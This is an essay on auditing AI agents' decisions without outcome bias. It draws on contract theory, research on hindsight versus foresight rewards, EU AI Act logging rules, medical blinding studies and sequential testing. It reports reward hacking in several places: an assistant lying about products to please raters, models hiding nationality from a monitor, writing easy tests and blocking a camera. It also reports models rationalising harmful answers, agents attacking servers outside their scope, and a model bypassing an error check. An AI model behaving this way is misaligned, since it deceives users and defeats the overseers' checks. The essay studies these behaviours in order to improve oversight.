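Economists have studied a neighbouring problem, which is how to pay someone whose work the employer cannot watch. In Holmstrom (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, an agent privately chooses how much effort *a* to make. Effort and chance together produce a payoff *x*, and the principal sees only the payoff. Fixed pay would protect the agent from bad luck but give no reason to work. Pay that follows the payoff gives a reason to work but exposes the agent to luck. The best contract *s*(*x*) satisfies

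*G*′(*x* − *s*(*x*)) ÷ *U*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ × *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) ÷ *f*(*x*, *a*).

The left side contains the values that the principal and the agent place on one more dollar. On the right, *f* is the probability density of the payoff at a given effort, and *f*ₐ is the rate at which it changes as effort rises. λ reflects the minimum that the agent will accept, and μ reflects the need for an incentive. The ratio *f*ₐ ÷ *f* is a likelihood ratio for a small change in effort. It is positive for results that extra effort would make more likely and negative for results that it would make less likely. Bonuses and penalties should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence about effort, and the size of the loss matters only as part of that evidence.

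Under the informativeness principle, from the same paper, a contract should include any further signal, however imperfect, that adds information about the agent's action beyond what the payoff contains. For the migration agent's supplier, this favours tying part of its pay to outages when the principal cannot see what the agent did. It also favours using the agent's logs. If the logs recorded the action completely, tying pay to outages would no longer be needed as an incentive.

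Holmstrom's proof relies on the assumption that it is enough to stop the agent from making slightly less effort, which economists call the first-order approach. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may fail without this assumption, and Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) give a new condition that also covers larger changes in effort. This condition matters for AI agents, which may be tempted to skip a safety check altogether rather than be a little less careful.

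### Who pays is a separate question from who was at fault

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. If the principal could watch him, he would make an effort of 1 and receive a flat ¼. Since the principal cannot, the repairman's pay depends on how long the machine lasts, and he makes an effort of ½. He gets 1/16 if it breaks at once, ¼ if it lasts the average time and 9/16 if it lasts twice as long.

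The repairman whose machine breaks at once has done the same work as the others. The principal knows this, because anyone who understands the contract can calculate how much effort a rational repairman will make under it, as Holmstrom acknowledges in a footnote. The principal has to pay less after early breakdowns because otherwise the repairman would have no reason to make the effort, so the low pay doesn't imply that he was lazy.

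Car insurance works similarly. Holmstrom shows that when care makes accidents less likely, the best policy includes a deductible, a part of each loss that the driver bears. Careful drivers pay it too. His formula also implies that if care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer is neutral about risk, every driver who has an accident should bear the same fixed amount. A large loss is then no better evidence of carelessness than a small one. Severe consequences can be a clue to negligence, as Baron and Hershey write, but only where care would have reduced the severity. An auditor should ask whether a sounder choice would have shortened the outage before treating its length as evidence about the decision.

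A principal may have good reasons to make the supplier of the migration agent pay for every outage, including the bad luck of case one. The supplier is better placed to improve the agent, and a simple rule avoids an argument about fault each time. Baron and Hershey also suggest that punishing by consequences can set clearer precedents, even when everyone knows what the actor knew. These reasons don't change the grade of the decision, so the record for case one should contain both a sound decision and a $5,000 charge. Counting the charges as bad decisions later would reintroduce outcome bias.

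### Should raters who train AI see the results?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. This reward plays the role of pay in Holmstrom's model, but his principle may not justify basing it on results, because the agent in his model chooses only how hard to work. An AI system may also learn to influence what its raters see or believe, and researchers disagree about whether basing the reward on results makes this problem better or worse.

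*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for showing results to raters. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people often rate an assistant's answers before anyone has acted on them. The rater has to guess how useful the advice will be, and the advice itself can influence that guess, so training rewards the assistant for raising expectations. *RLHS* proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which another model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this before rating the answer. The simulated facts may be inaccurate, but they do not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting them.

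The test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. A language model played both the customer and the rater. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that failed their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, one Llama 2 model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

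The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants based on a Llama 3 model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the result, customers could hardly tell the two assistants apart, which is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward a model for looking helpful. The experiments are weaker evidence about results that depend on luck. The assistant could see the product details, so if a customer ended up with the wrong television, the advice had very probably been bad or misleading. The experiments do not show whether hindsight raters would also mark down honest advice that turned out badly by chance, as raters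 in studies of outcome bias do.

### The case for rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *MONA*. They worry about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially about hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards all the earlier actions that helped produce a good result. A system can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to fool a later evaluation, even if no human understands the plan.

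Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training rewards each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be later:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The overseer's approval must not depend on what the action led to.

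In one test, a Gemini 1.5 model reviewed loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality and then deciding from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never caught it. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions but not those of the model trained with MONA.

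The other two experiments gave similar results. In one, a model wrote both software and the tests for it, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code, judged by tests it had never seen. In the other, a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes.

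In a further experiment, the researchers kept the short-sighted training but based approval on hindsight, using a result instead of the overseer's forecast. A frozen copy of the model finished each loan application, and the quality of its decision determined the approval for the summary. The hidden signals returned because the model learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality.

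Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a concrete way hindsight feedback can fail. They rank six ways of forming an approval by how much each depends on results. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In their main experiments, the overseer instead judges how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what it does next. Less safe options include using a prediction market to make the forecast and running the task in a simulator. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real result, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

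The two methods mostly address different failures. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot stop a single answer from flattering or misleading the person who rates it. Their analysis implies that a MONA system still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good consequences, which is the fault Liang and colleagues measured. Hindsight ratings help with this fault, but they reward whatever plan leads to a good-looking result. A short conversation about televisions leaves little room for such a plan, but an agent that works for days on a company's systems has much more. Farquhar and colleagues would keep foresight for future superhuman systems and address misleading single answers in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools.

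An overseer who judges actions by foresight will not approve a brilliant action that they cannot understand. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but helped win the game. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

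Something also has to produce the forecasts. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world. In the original project's published data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. With the best version, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and describes the work as a pilot.

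Developers still use results to judge decisions. *RELACE* (2026) estimates how much credit each of a language agent's actions deserves after the task ends. An earlier, frozen version of the model scores each action twice, once with only the information available at that step and once with the final outcome added. The method uses the difference between the two scores to estimate the credit. This is close to the kind of feedback that MONA rules out.

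A possible compromise is to use results to check the grader rather than to grade each decision. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes RubricForge, which develops a written marking scheme by comparing its scores for whole runs with automatic records of how those runs ended. The scheme is then fixed, and a judge applies it without seeing any rewards. People can read the scheme and dispute it. It is used to measure agents, not to train them, so no agent learns to exploit it. An auditor could similarly hide the result of each case from human reviewers and check later whether the decisions they graded highly turned out better on average.

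## Grading a decision as of the moment it was made

The procedure has five steps. The principal keeps a full record. Someone then removes everything after the moment of decision, including the outcome. A reviewer grades what remains against a fixed checklist, then checks what other competent agents would have done with the same information. The reviewer learns the outcome only after that.

### What the record must hold

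Most of this depends on what the principal saved before anything went wrong.

| Part of the record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions | What the principal wanted and allowed |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Everything the system had read | What it knew |
| Options it considered | Whether it overlooked a better one |
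| Any risk estimate written before acting | Which odds it was acting on |
| Written reasoning | How it claims to have got from the facts to the choice |
| Actions, with times | What came before the choice and what came after |
| Snapshot of the files it could reach | What it could have found out |

People tend to save the transcript but not the snapshot. The transcript contains only what the agent read. In case two of the migration example, the agent never opened the log with the 10% figure, so a reviewer with only the transcript would conclude that nobody could have known the figure.

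The snapshot also makes it possible to replay the decision by running the same AI system again from the same recorded situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on how to investigate harmful actions by AI models, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum needed for a replay. Even those may not be enough, because the agent may have used live outside services that have since changed. The essay suggests using a language model to simulate those services' replies. That may be the best available fix, but a simulated reply is a guess and could be wrong about whatever decided the case.

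The agent should have no way to edit its own record. Before knowing any results, the principal also has to decide which records to keep in full, for instance every action above a certain cost plus a random sample of the rest. A company that saves full records only after outages will have none for the reckless choices that ended well.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make part of this compulsory. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. "High-risk" covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

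In July 2026, the European Union postponed the duty through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep whatever data the office needs to check compliance.

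According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is short for an audit, since a pattern of bad decisions may take longer to become visible.

Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. It does not mention options, risk estimates or reasoning for any system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy the law where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures in that work come from unclear delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Unfinished technical standards may settle some of this. In June, Smith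 (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft. The European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), entered its enquiry stage in late May.

An agent that only moves a company's database would usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, so its principal has to decide which records to keep without legal guidance. Even a log that satisfied Article 12 of the Act could be useless for grading a decision.

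### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

The agent's recorded reasoning may leave out what actually drove the choice, or justify a conclusion that training had already favoured. It is still the part of the record that reviewers are most tempted to rely on, because it reads like an explanation.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately produced the second problem in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then trained both the original and the copies with rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end, both gave harmful answers at about the same rate, but their reasoning differed. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules did not cover the request,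 for example because a shiv (an improvised knife) is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

After training that rewarded the forbidden answer, the model made the same argument almost every time. A reviewer who read those arguments one at a time would probably record a mistake, because the model would seem to have considered the rule and misjudged its scope. The experiment can't settle whether the model in some sense believed the argument, but it does show that a plausible excuse in the reasoning is poor evidence of an honest error.

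In a second experiment, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks through rewards, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues also summarise a study by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that reading a model's reasoning catches cheating on coding tasks far better than watching its actions alone, but that training a model against such a monitor teaches it to hide its intent. In another study they summarise, Colognese and Ward (2026) gave models an anti-cheating character and then rewarded them for cheating. The models that learned to cheat did so more often without mentioning it in their reasoning.

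The reasoning is worth keeping, but some of it deserves more weight than the rest. When OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Such an admission is hard to explain if the agent thought it had permission. An argument that the rules do not apply is about as likely from an agent making excuses as from one that has honestly misread them, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Where possible, the reviewer should rely on actions instead, such as which files the agent opened and when. Another problem is that some suppliers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

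### Cutting the record and hiding the result

The cut belongs at the last moment when the agent could still have chosen differently. For the migration, that is just before the command that starts the fast method. If the agent notices trouble ten minutes later and has to decide whether to carry on, that is a new decision with its own cut and grade.

Even with the outage report removed, later messages ("any update on the restore?"), ticket titles, file names and the date of the review request reveal the outcome. If the company reviews only failures, every reviewer also knows the outcome before opening the file, so the set of cases has to include migrations that went well.

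Asking reviewers to disregard the result is much easier, but the experiments by Baron and Hershey and by Nakayashiki suggest that it doesn't work well. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found outcome bias in professionals grading work in their own field. Sixty-two supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam each read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis and never considered a plausible alternative. In one case, the trainee gave a breathless patient antibiotics for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that differed only in the ending.

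The trainees made the same error in both cases, but on a scale from 1 to 10, the supervisors gave them an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The lowest passing mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the worse outcome moved the average from a pass to a fail.

About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written feedback concerned the trainee's process, so the result can shift a grade even when the review discusses only process. The supervisors scored each case again after writing their feedback, and the scores hardly changed. Hiding the result from reviewers therefore seems to work better than having them reflect after they learn it.

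Radiology offers a small trial of outcome-blind review, in which graders work from a record that hides the result. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, sent radiologists images from six CT scans. One scan came from a malpractice lawsuit, and the researchers mixed it with five unrelated ones so that nobody would recognise it (AuntMinnie, *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*). Expert witnesses in the lawsuit had called three findings critical. According to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*, none of the 31 radiologists reported the fracture high in the spine or the 1 mm widening of some joints. Nineteen reported the third finding, a fracture lower down. Carelessness doesn't explain the misses, because 30 of the 31 found everything in a scan of another badly injured patient whose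 case had never led to a lawsuit.

The striking gap between the witnesses and the blinded readers has at least two possible causes. The witnesses knew about the injury and the lawsuit, and one side was paying them. *Expert witness blinding strategies to mitigate bias in radiology malpractice cases*, by Itri, Fotenos and colleagues, lists contextual bias alongside hindsight and outcome bias as influences on this kind of testimony, and one lawsuit isn't enough to separate their effects. Health Imaging's *AJR* quotes Semelka calling the data a pilot. Separating the effects matters less to an auditor than to a psychologist, because blinding removes both the context and the result.

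Reviewers may judge less fairly when they see a lucky reckless agent and an unlucky careful one side by side. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked participants to evaluate someone with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, someone with selfish intentions whose action turned out well, or both together. People who saw both gave more weight to the outcomes than people who saw only one, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The pattern held when participants handed out rewards and punishments, and when they recommended how much money to give to investment managers. In the last experiment, drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the outcomes helped people who saw both to overcome the bias.

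Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. Her three co-authors on this paper say that she collected none of its data and that only Sezer and Zhang had access to it. Their statement is on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers.

The practical lesson is to mix failures and successes among the cases but finish grading each one before opening the next. When the result can't be hidden, for example because the whole company remembers the outage, the reviewer can at least write down what the agent knew and was trying to do before reading the incident report. This is close to what helped in the last experiment.

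### The grading sheet

The reviewer grades the decision against a list of standards that the principal fixed in advance. Without that list, the reviewer could easily read about the decision first and then choose a standard that it failed.

Suppose the company told the agent to move the database by Monday at the lowest average cost, using either a fast method or a slower one. At 14:02, the agent wrote that the fast method carried a 2% risk of an outage, citing the supplier's manual. At 14:10, it started the fast method. The folder containing the manual also held the log of the previous migration, which listed a 10% risk for this database. The agent had listed the folder's contents at 13:58 but never opened the log. The reviewer receives everything up to 14:10.

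| Item | Question | What the record contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Did the agent consider the reasonable alternatives? | A comparison of the slow and fast methods | Sound |
| Information sought | Did it look for facts that were cheap to find and could have changed its choice? | A folder listing at 13:58, with the log unopened | Poor |
| Probabilities | Did its estimate follow from what it had read? | 2%, from the manual, written at 14:02 | Sound |
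| Stakes | Did it weigh the possible loss as well as the gain? | $200 saved against $5,000 for an outage | Sound |
| Authorisation | Had the principal allowed the action? | Instructions that permit either method | Sound |
| Reversibility | Could it undo the action, and did it prepare for that? | A backup made at 14:05, though nobody can pause the fast method | Sound |

The poor grade needs a justification, because an agent can't read every file it has access to. The test is whether looking was worth the trouble, given what the agent knew at 13:58. The manual gives 2% for databases in general. Let *q* be the chance, as a sensible agent would have put it, that the log would reveal a 10% risk for this particular database. Otherwise the log would confirm the 2%. Without looking, the expected value of the fast method is

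(1 − *q*) × $100 − *q* × $300 = $100 − $400*q*,

which favours the fast method as long as *q* is below 25%. An agent that looks can switch to the slow method when the news is bad, so it expects (1 − *q*) × $100. The difference is *q* × $300. At *q* = 20%, opening the log is worth $60, and even at *q* = 1% it is worth $3. Reading one file costs an agent a few cents.

Reviewers should not average the grades. The agent did well on five of the six items but still made a poor decision, because getting the sixth right would have changed its choice. An unauthorised action is the clearest example of a failure that outweighs the other grades, since careful arithmetic does not make up for it.

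At the bottom of the sheet, the reviewer writes the two expected values from the opening example, +$100 using the risk the agent believed and −$300 using the risk it could have found. The provisional verdict is that the agent made a mistake because of a false belief it could have avoided. Nothing on the sheet points to bad intent. That would change if another part of the record showed that the agent had already seen the log's contents, for example in an earlier session.

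### The substitution test

The reviewer's idea of what the agent should have done may still be unrealistic. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends a check for this, which he credits to Neil Johnston. Investigators ask whether someone with similar training and experience would have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual makes little sense, and the investigators should look at the equipment, the instructions or how the organisation set up the work.

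With people, this is usually a thought experiment, although the 31 radiologists came close to carrying it out. Anyone who has the snapshot can run it for an AI agent. The auditor restores the situation at 13:58, gives it to other capable models, and counts how many open the log before choosing. The models need the restored files because a transcript alone would give them no log to open. Like the human reviewer, they must not know about the outage.

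If three other models open the log in 51 of 60 runs, the oversight was avoidable. Rerunning the agent's own model shows whether it was a slip or a habit. If that model opens the log in 18 of 20 runs, the oversight was a slip. If it opens the log in only one of 20, the oversight is a habit that will recur at the next migration and needs a different fix from a slip.

A version that takes less work is to ask the model about the situation in the third person. In one investigation from *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a code library and save its work. The library was full of old errors, and the check blocked the save until someone dealt with them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check. When the investigators described the same situation in the third person, it never answered that the errors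 should be left alone. This is evidence against the model having misunderstood the task. It is weaker evidence about what the model had in mind during the run, because an agent can know the right answer when asked and still not think of it in the middle of a job.

Like Reason's human version, the substitution test has the weakness that common practice can be bad practice. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may all trust supplier manuals too readily. The test also has no set pass mark. Nineteen of 31 radiologists saw the lower fracture, and it isn't obvious whether that makes missing it negligent. The principal should choose a threshold before running the test, and a higher one where the stakes are higher. When most substitutes make the same error, the sheet should still contain the poor grade, but the remedy is more likely to be a better instruction ("read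 the previous log first") than a different agent.

### Revealing the result

The reviewer now learns that the database went down, since hiding this result may also have hidden real evidence. The reviewer may change any grade but has to write down which new fact justifies the change and whether the agent could have known it at 14:10. Both versions of the sheet stay on file.

Suppose the incident report traces the outage to a fault that the agent's own test flagged at 14:04, in a line of output the reviewer missed. The reviewer can then reasonably lower the grade for probabilities, because the warning was available before the agent made its choice. "The risk was clearly too high" doesn't justify a lower grade, because the only new evidence for it is the outage. If the report instead reveals a fault that no test could have detected, the reviewer should revise the estimate for the next migration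 but keep the agent's grade the same.

The logged reasons also let the principal check the reviewers. If reviewers lower many grades after failures and almost none after successes, some of the difference may be fair, since failures carry more information when they are rare. But if most reductions cite no fact the agent could have had, the reviewers are again grading outcomes instead of decisions.

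### A precedent in company law

Courts face a similar problem when shareholders sue over a business decision that lost money. Many apply the business judgment rule, which is best known from the courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Under this rule, a judge presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise.

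The legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998), explains the rule as an adaptation to hindsight bias. Business decisions come before judges because they failed, and telling people to ignore what they learned afterward does little good. If courts asked whether directors had been careless, they would punish many who were only unlucky. A doctor accused of negligence can point to what other doctors customarily do, which gives the court a standard that existed before the injury. Directors making a one-off decision seldom have such a standard, so the case for courts staying out altogether is stronger.

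Critics object that the rule shields carelessness. For example, Disney's directors were sued after they dismissed the company's president, Michael Ovitz, who left after 14 months with about $130 million. The Delaware courts found for the directors, even though the trial judge thought their conduct fell well short of best practice. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without having read the agreement. The next year, the state's legislature allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness.

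An auditor of AI agents can ask questions in the same order as the court. The court first asks whether the directors had a conflict of interest, then whether they informed themselves, and if they pass, it does not second-guess close calls. The agent in case two would fail the second test, much as the directors in *Van Gorkom* did. The agent in case three had something like a conflict of interest, because it was scored on speed while its principal cared about cost.

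The presumption of good faith is harder to justify for an AI agent. Directors get the benefit of the doubt partly because the threat of personal liability would make them too cautious, but an agent has no personal assets at risk. Good faith is also what the auditor is trying to establish. Rachlinski's argument is strongest where nobody can reconstruct the decision or compare it with a standard, but an auditor with a full snapshot can often do both. If the record is too incomplete for that, leaving the grade open is fairer than either presumption.

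### Where the grading goes wrong

Blinding the reviewer achieves little if someone who knows the result prepares the file. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same problem in medical research, where a committee may not know which treatment a patient received but still relies on a summary written by a researcher who does. An engineer who has spent the night restoring the database may write that the agent "went ahead with the fast method despite an unread log", which is accurate but lets the reviewer guess that the migration failed. Having software cut off the original files at a set time is safer than having anyone summarise them. The auditor can also ask reviewers to guess each result after grading. If half the migrations in the set failed and reviewers guess right nearly every time, they have probably seen something that reveals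 the results, because even a reckless choice with a 10% risk of failure usually ends well.

A missing option is harder to spot, since the reviewer tends to grade the choice among the options that the agent listed. Suppose the engineers could have rehearsed the fast method on a copy of the database for $40, and a rehearsal exposes nine in ten of the faults that would cause an outage. The agent would then use the slow method if it found a fault and the fast one if it didn't. At a 10% risk, 90% of migrations save $200, 1% cost a net $4,800 because the rehearsal missed the fault, and the other 9% break even:

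(0.90 × $200) − (0.01 × $4,800) − $40 = $92.

At a 2% risk, the same calculation gives about $146, compared with $100 for going straight to the fast method. The rehearsal would have been the best choice at either risk. Even the agent in case one would therefore have missed a better option, and "sound" in the options row would be wrong. The trainees in Rotterdam made this kind of error in all six cases, and their supervisors still gave them a passing average when the patient got better. To guard against this error, someone who knows the work but not the result should list the options before reading the agent's list.

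A risk estimate written after the event can make the verdict too lenient or too harsh. If someone asks the agent for its estimate once the database is down, it may say 2%, which makes a reckless choice look like bad luck. It may also say 10%, because the outage now makes the method look dangerous, and an agent that honestly believed 2% then appears to have known the risk was higher. If the record shows that the estimate was written after 14:10, the reviewer should treat it as missing, write "unknown" in the probabilities row, and grade the decision only against the odds that the agent could have found.

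## How many decisions it takes to tell a bad policy from bad luck

When records have too little detail to judge individual decisions, an auditor can still count the agent's good and bad outcomes. One outage is weak evidence of a bad policy. In the earlier calculation, it lowered the auditor's confidence in the agent only from 90% to 64%. More outcomes give stronger evidence. With the odds in the migration example, about 65 migrations are enough to tell a bad policy from bad luck, but telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one takes about 2,000.

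### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose again that the fast method fails in 2% of migrations under a sound policy and in 10% under an unsound one. The auditor decides in advance to flag the agent if it causes a certain number of outages. Flagging a sound agent is a false alarm, and failing to flag an unsound one is a missed detection. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, as does QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. A test's power is the probability that it flags an unsound agent, so a test with 90% power misses one in ten.

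With 65 migrations, the binomial distribution gives these error rates.

| Flag the agent at | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more outages | 14.1% | 96.4% |
| 4 or more outages | 4.1% | 90.0% |
| 5 or more outages | 1.0% | 79.1% |

For a fixed number of migrations, the auditor can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. According to Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, engineers generally tolerate 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections, but these rates are only conventions. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed detection costs the principal an average of $300 at every later migration, so a principal who runs many migrations might prefer to flag at three.

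### The number of decisions for two failure rates

Let *p*₀ be the failure rate of a sound policy and *p*₁ the rate that the auditor wants to detect. The number of decisions is approximately

*n* = [(*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The constants come from the normal distribution: *a* = 1.645 for 5% false alarms and *b* = 1.282 for 90% power. Each square root measures how much a single result varies by chance. For 2% against 10%,

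*n* = [(1.645 × 0.14 + 1.282 × 0.30) ÷ 0.08]² ≈ 59,

or roughly 60 migrations. The true number is a little higher, because outages come in whole numbers and follow the binomial distribution. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the same normal approximation and points out that it is one. With exactly 60 migrations and a flag at four outages, the power is only 86%. It reaches 90% at 65.

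The gap between the two rates affects *n* most, because the formula divides by the gap and then squares the result. If the rates are 2% and 3%, the gap is an eighth as large and *n* is about 2,000.

The principal may not need to detect such a small gap. The two methods break even at a 4% risk, so at 3% the fast method still gains an average of $50 per migration, and at 5% it loses an average of $50. Telling 5% from 2% takes about 290 migrations. A sensible choice for *p*₁ is therefore a failure rate that would make the principal change something.

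All these figures assume that the auditor knows the sound rate. If the only benchmark is another agent's record, which is also subject to luck, the auditor needs about 150 migrations from each agent to tell 2% from 10%.

### Wald's sequential test

The fixed test works only if the auditor looks once, after the 65th migration. An auditor might instead recalculate after every migration and flag the agent as soon as the count would occur less than 5% of the time under a sound policy. Over 65 migrations, this auditor would flag a sound agent about 12% of the time.

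Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presents a test that lets an auditor check the results after every decision. The auditor keeps a running score, the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the results so far at a 10% failure rate divided by their probability at a 2% failure rate, so a higher score is stronger evidence that the agent has the higher failure rate.

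- Each failure adds ln(0.10 ÷ 0.02) = 1.61.
- Each success subtracts 0.085, because ln(0.90 ÷ 0.98) = −0.085.
- The auditor flags the agent if the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89.
- The auditor clears the agent if the score falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25.

Two failures at the start bring the score to 3.22, which is enough to flag the agent. Twenty-seven straight successes bring it to −2.30, which clears the agent. The table restates the limits as a rule that can be applied without logarithms.

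| Outages so far | Flag if the latest one came by migration | Otherwise, clear if there is no other by migration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 |
| 1 | – | 47 |
| 2 | 5 | 67 |
| 3 | 25 | 87 |
| 4 | 45 | 107 |

The test usually finishes sooner than the fixed one. It takes about 42 migrations on average if the agent's failure rate is 2% and about 35 if it is 10%. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that when one of the two failure rates is the true one, no test with the same error rates needs fewer decisions on average. A run can still last longer than 65 migrations, and runs tend to be longest when the true rate lies between the two the auditor chose.

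*Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of online course notes, gives a guarantee that is useful to an auditor who plans to watch an agent indefinitely. If the agent is sound, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever exceeds 1 ÷ α is at most α. For α = 5%, that threshold is a ratio of 20, or a score of 3.00. The auditor can therefore drop the lower limit, keep counting for years and flag the agent only if its score exceeds 3.00, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

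An agent can pass the test and still have a bad policy. One that fails 10% of the time has a 5.8% chance of succeeding in its first 27 decisions, and one that fails 3% of the time has a 44% chance. The test also can't detect failures too rare to appear in the count.

### Why poker takes hundreds of thousands of hands

Poker players have the same problem with money instead of outages. They measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. A good professional might win an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds over the same 100 hands. For an average amount rather than a failure rate, the formula becomes

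*n* = [(*a* + *b*) × standard deviation ÷ edge]² = (2.927 × 100 ÷ 5)² ≈ 3,400 blocks of 100 hands,

or about 340,000 hands. A player who judges their strategy by last weekend's winnings is learning almost entirely from luck.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a poker match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four human professionals over 13 days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

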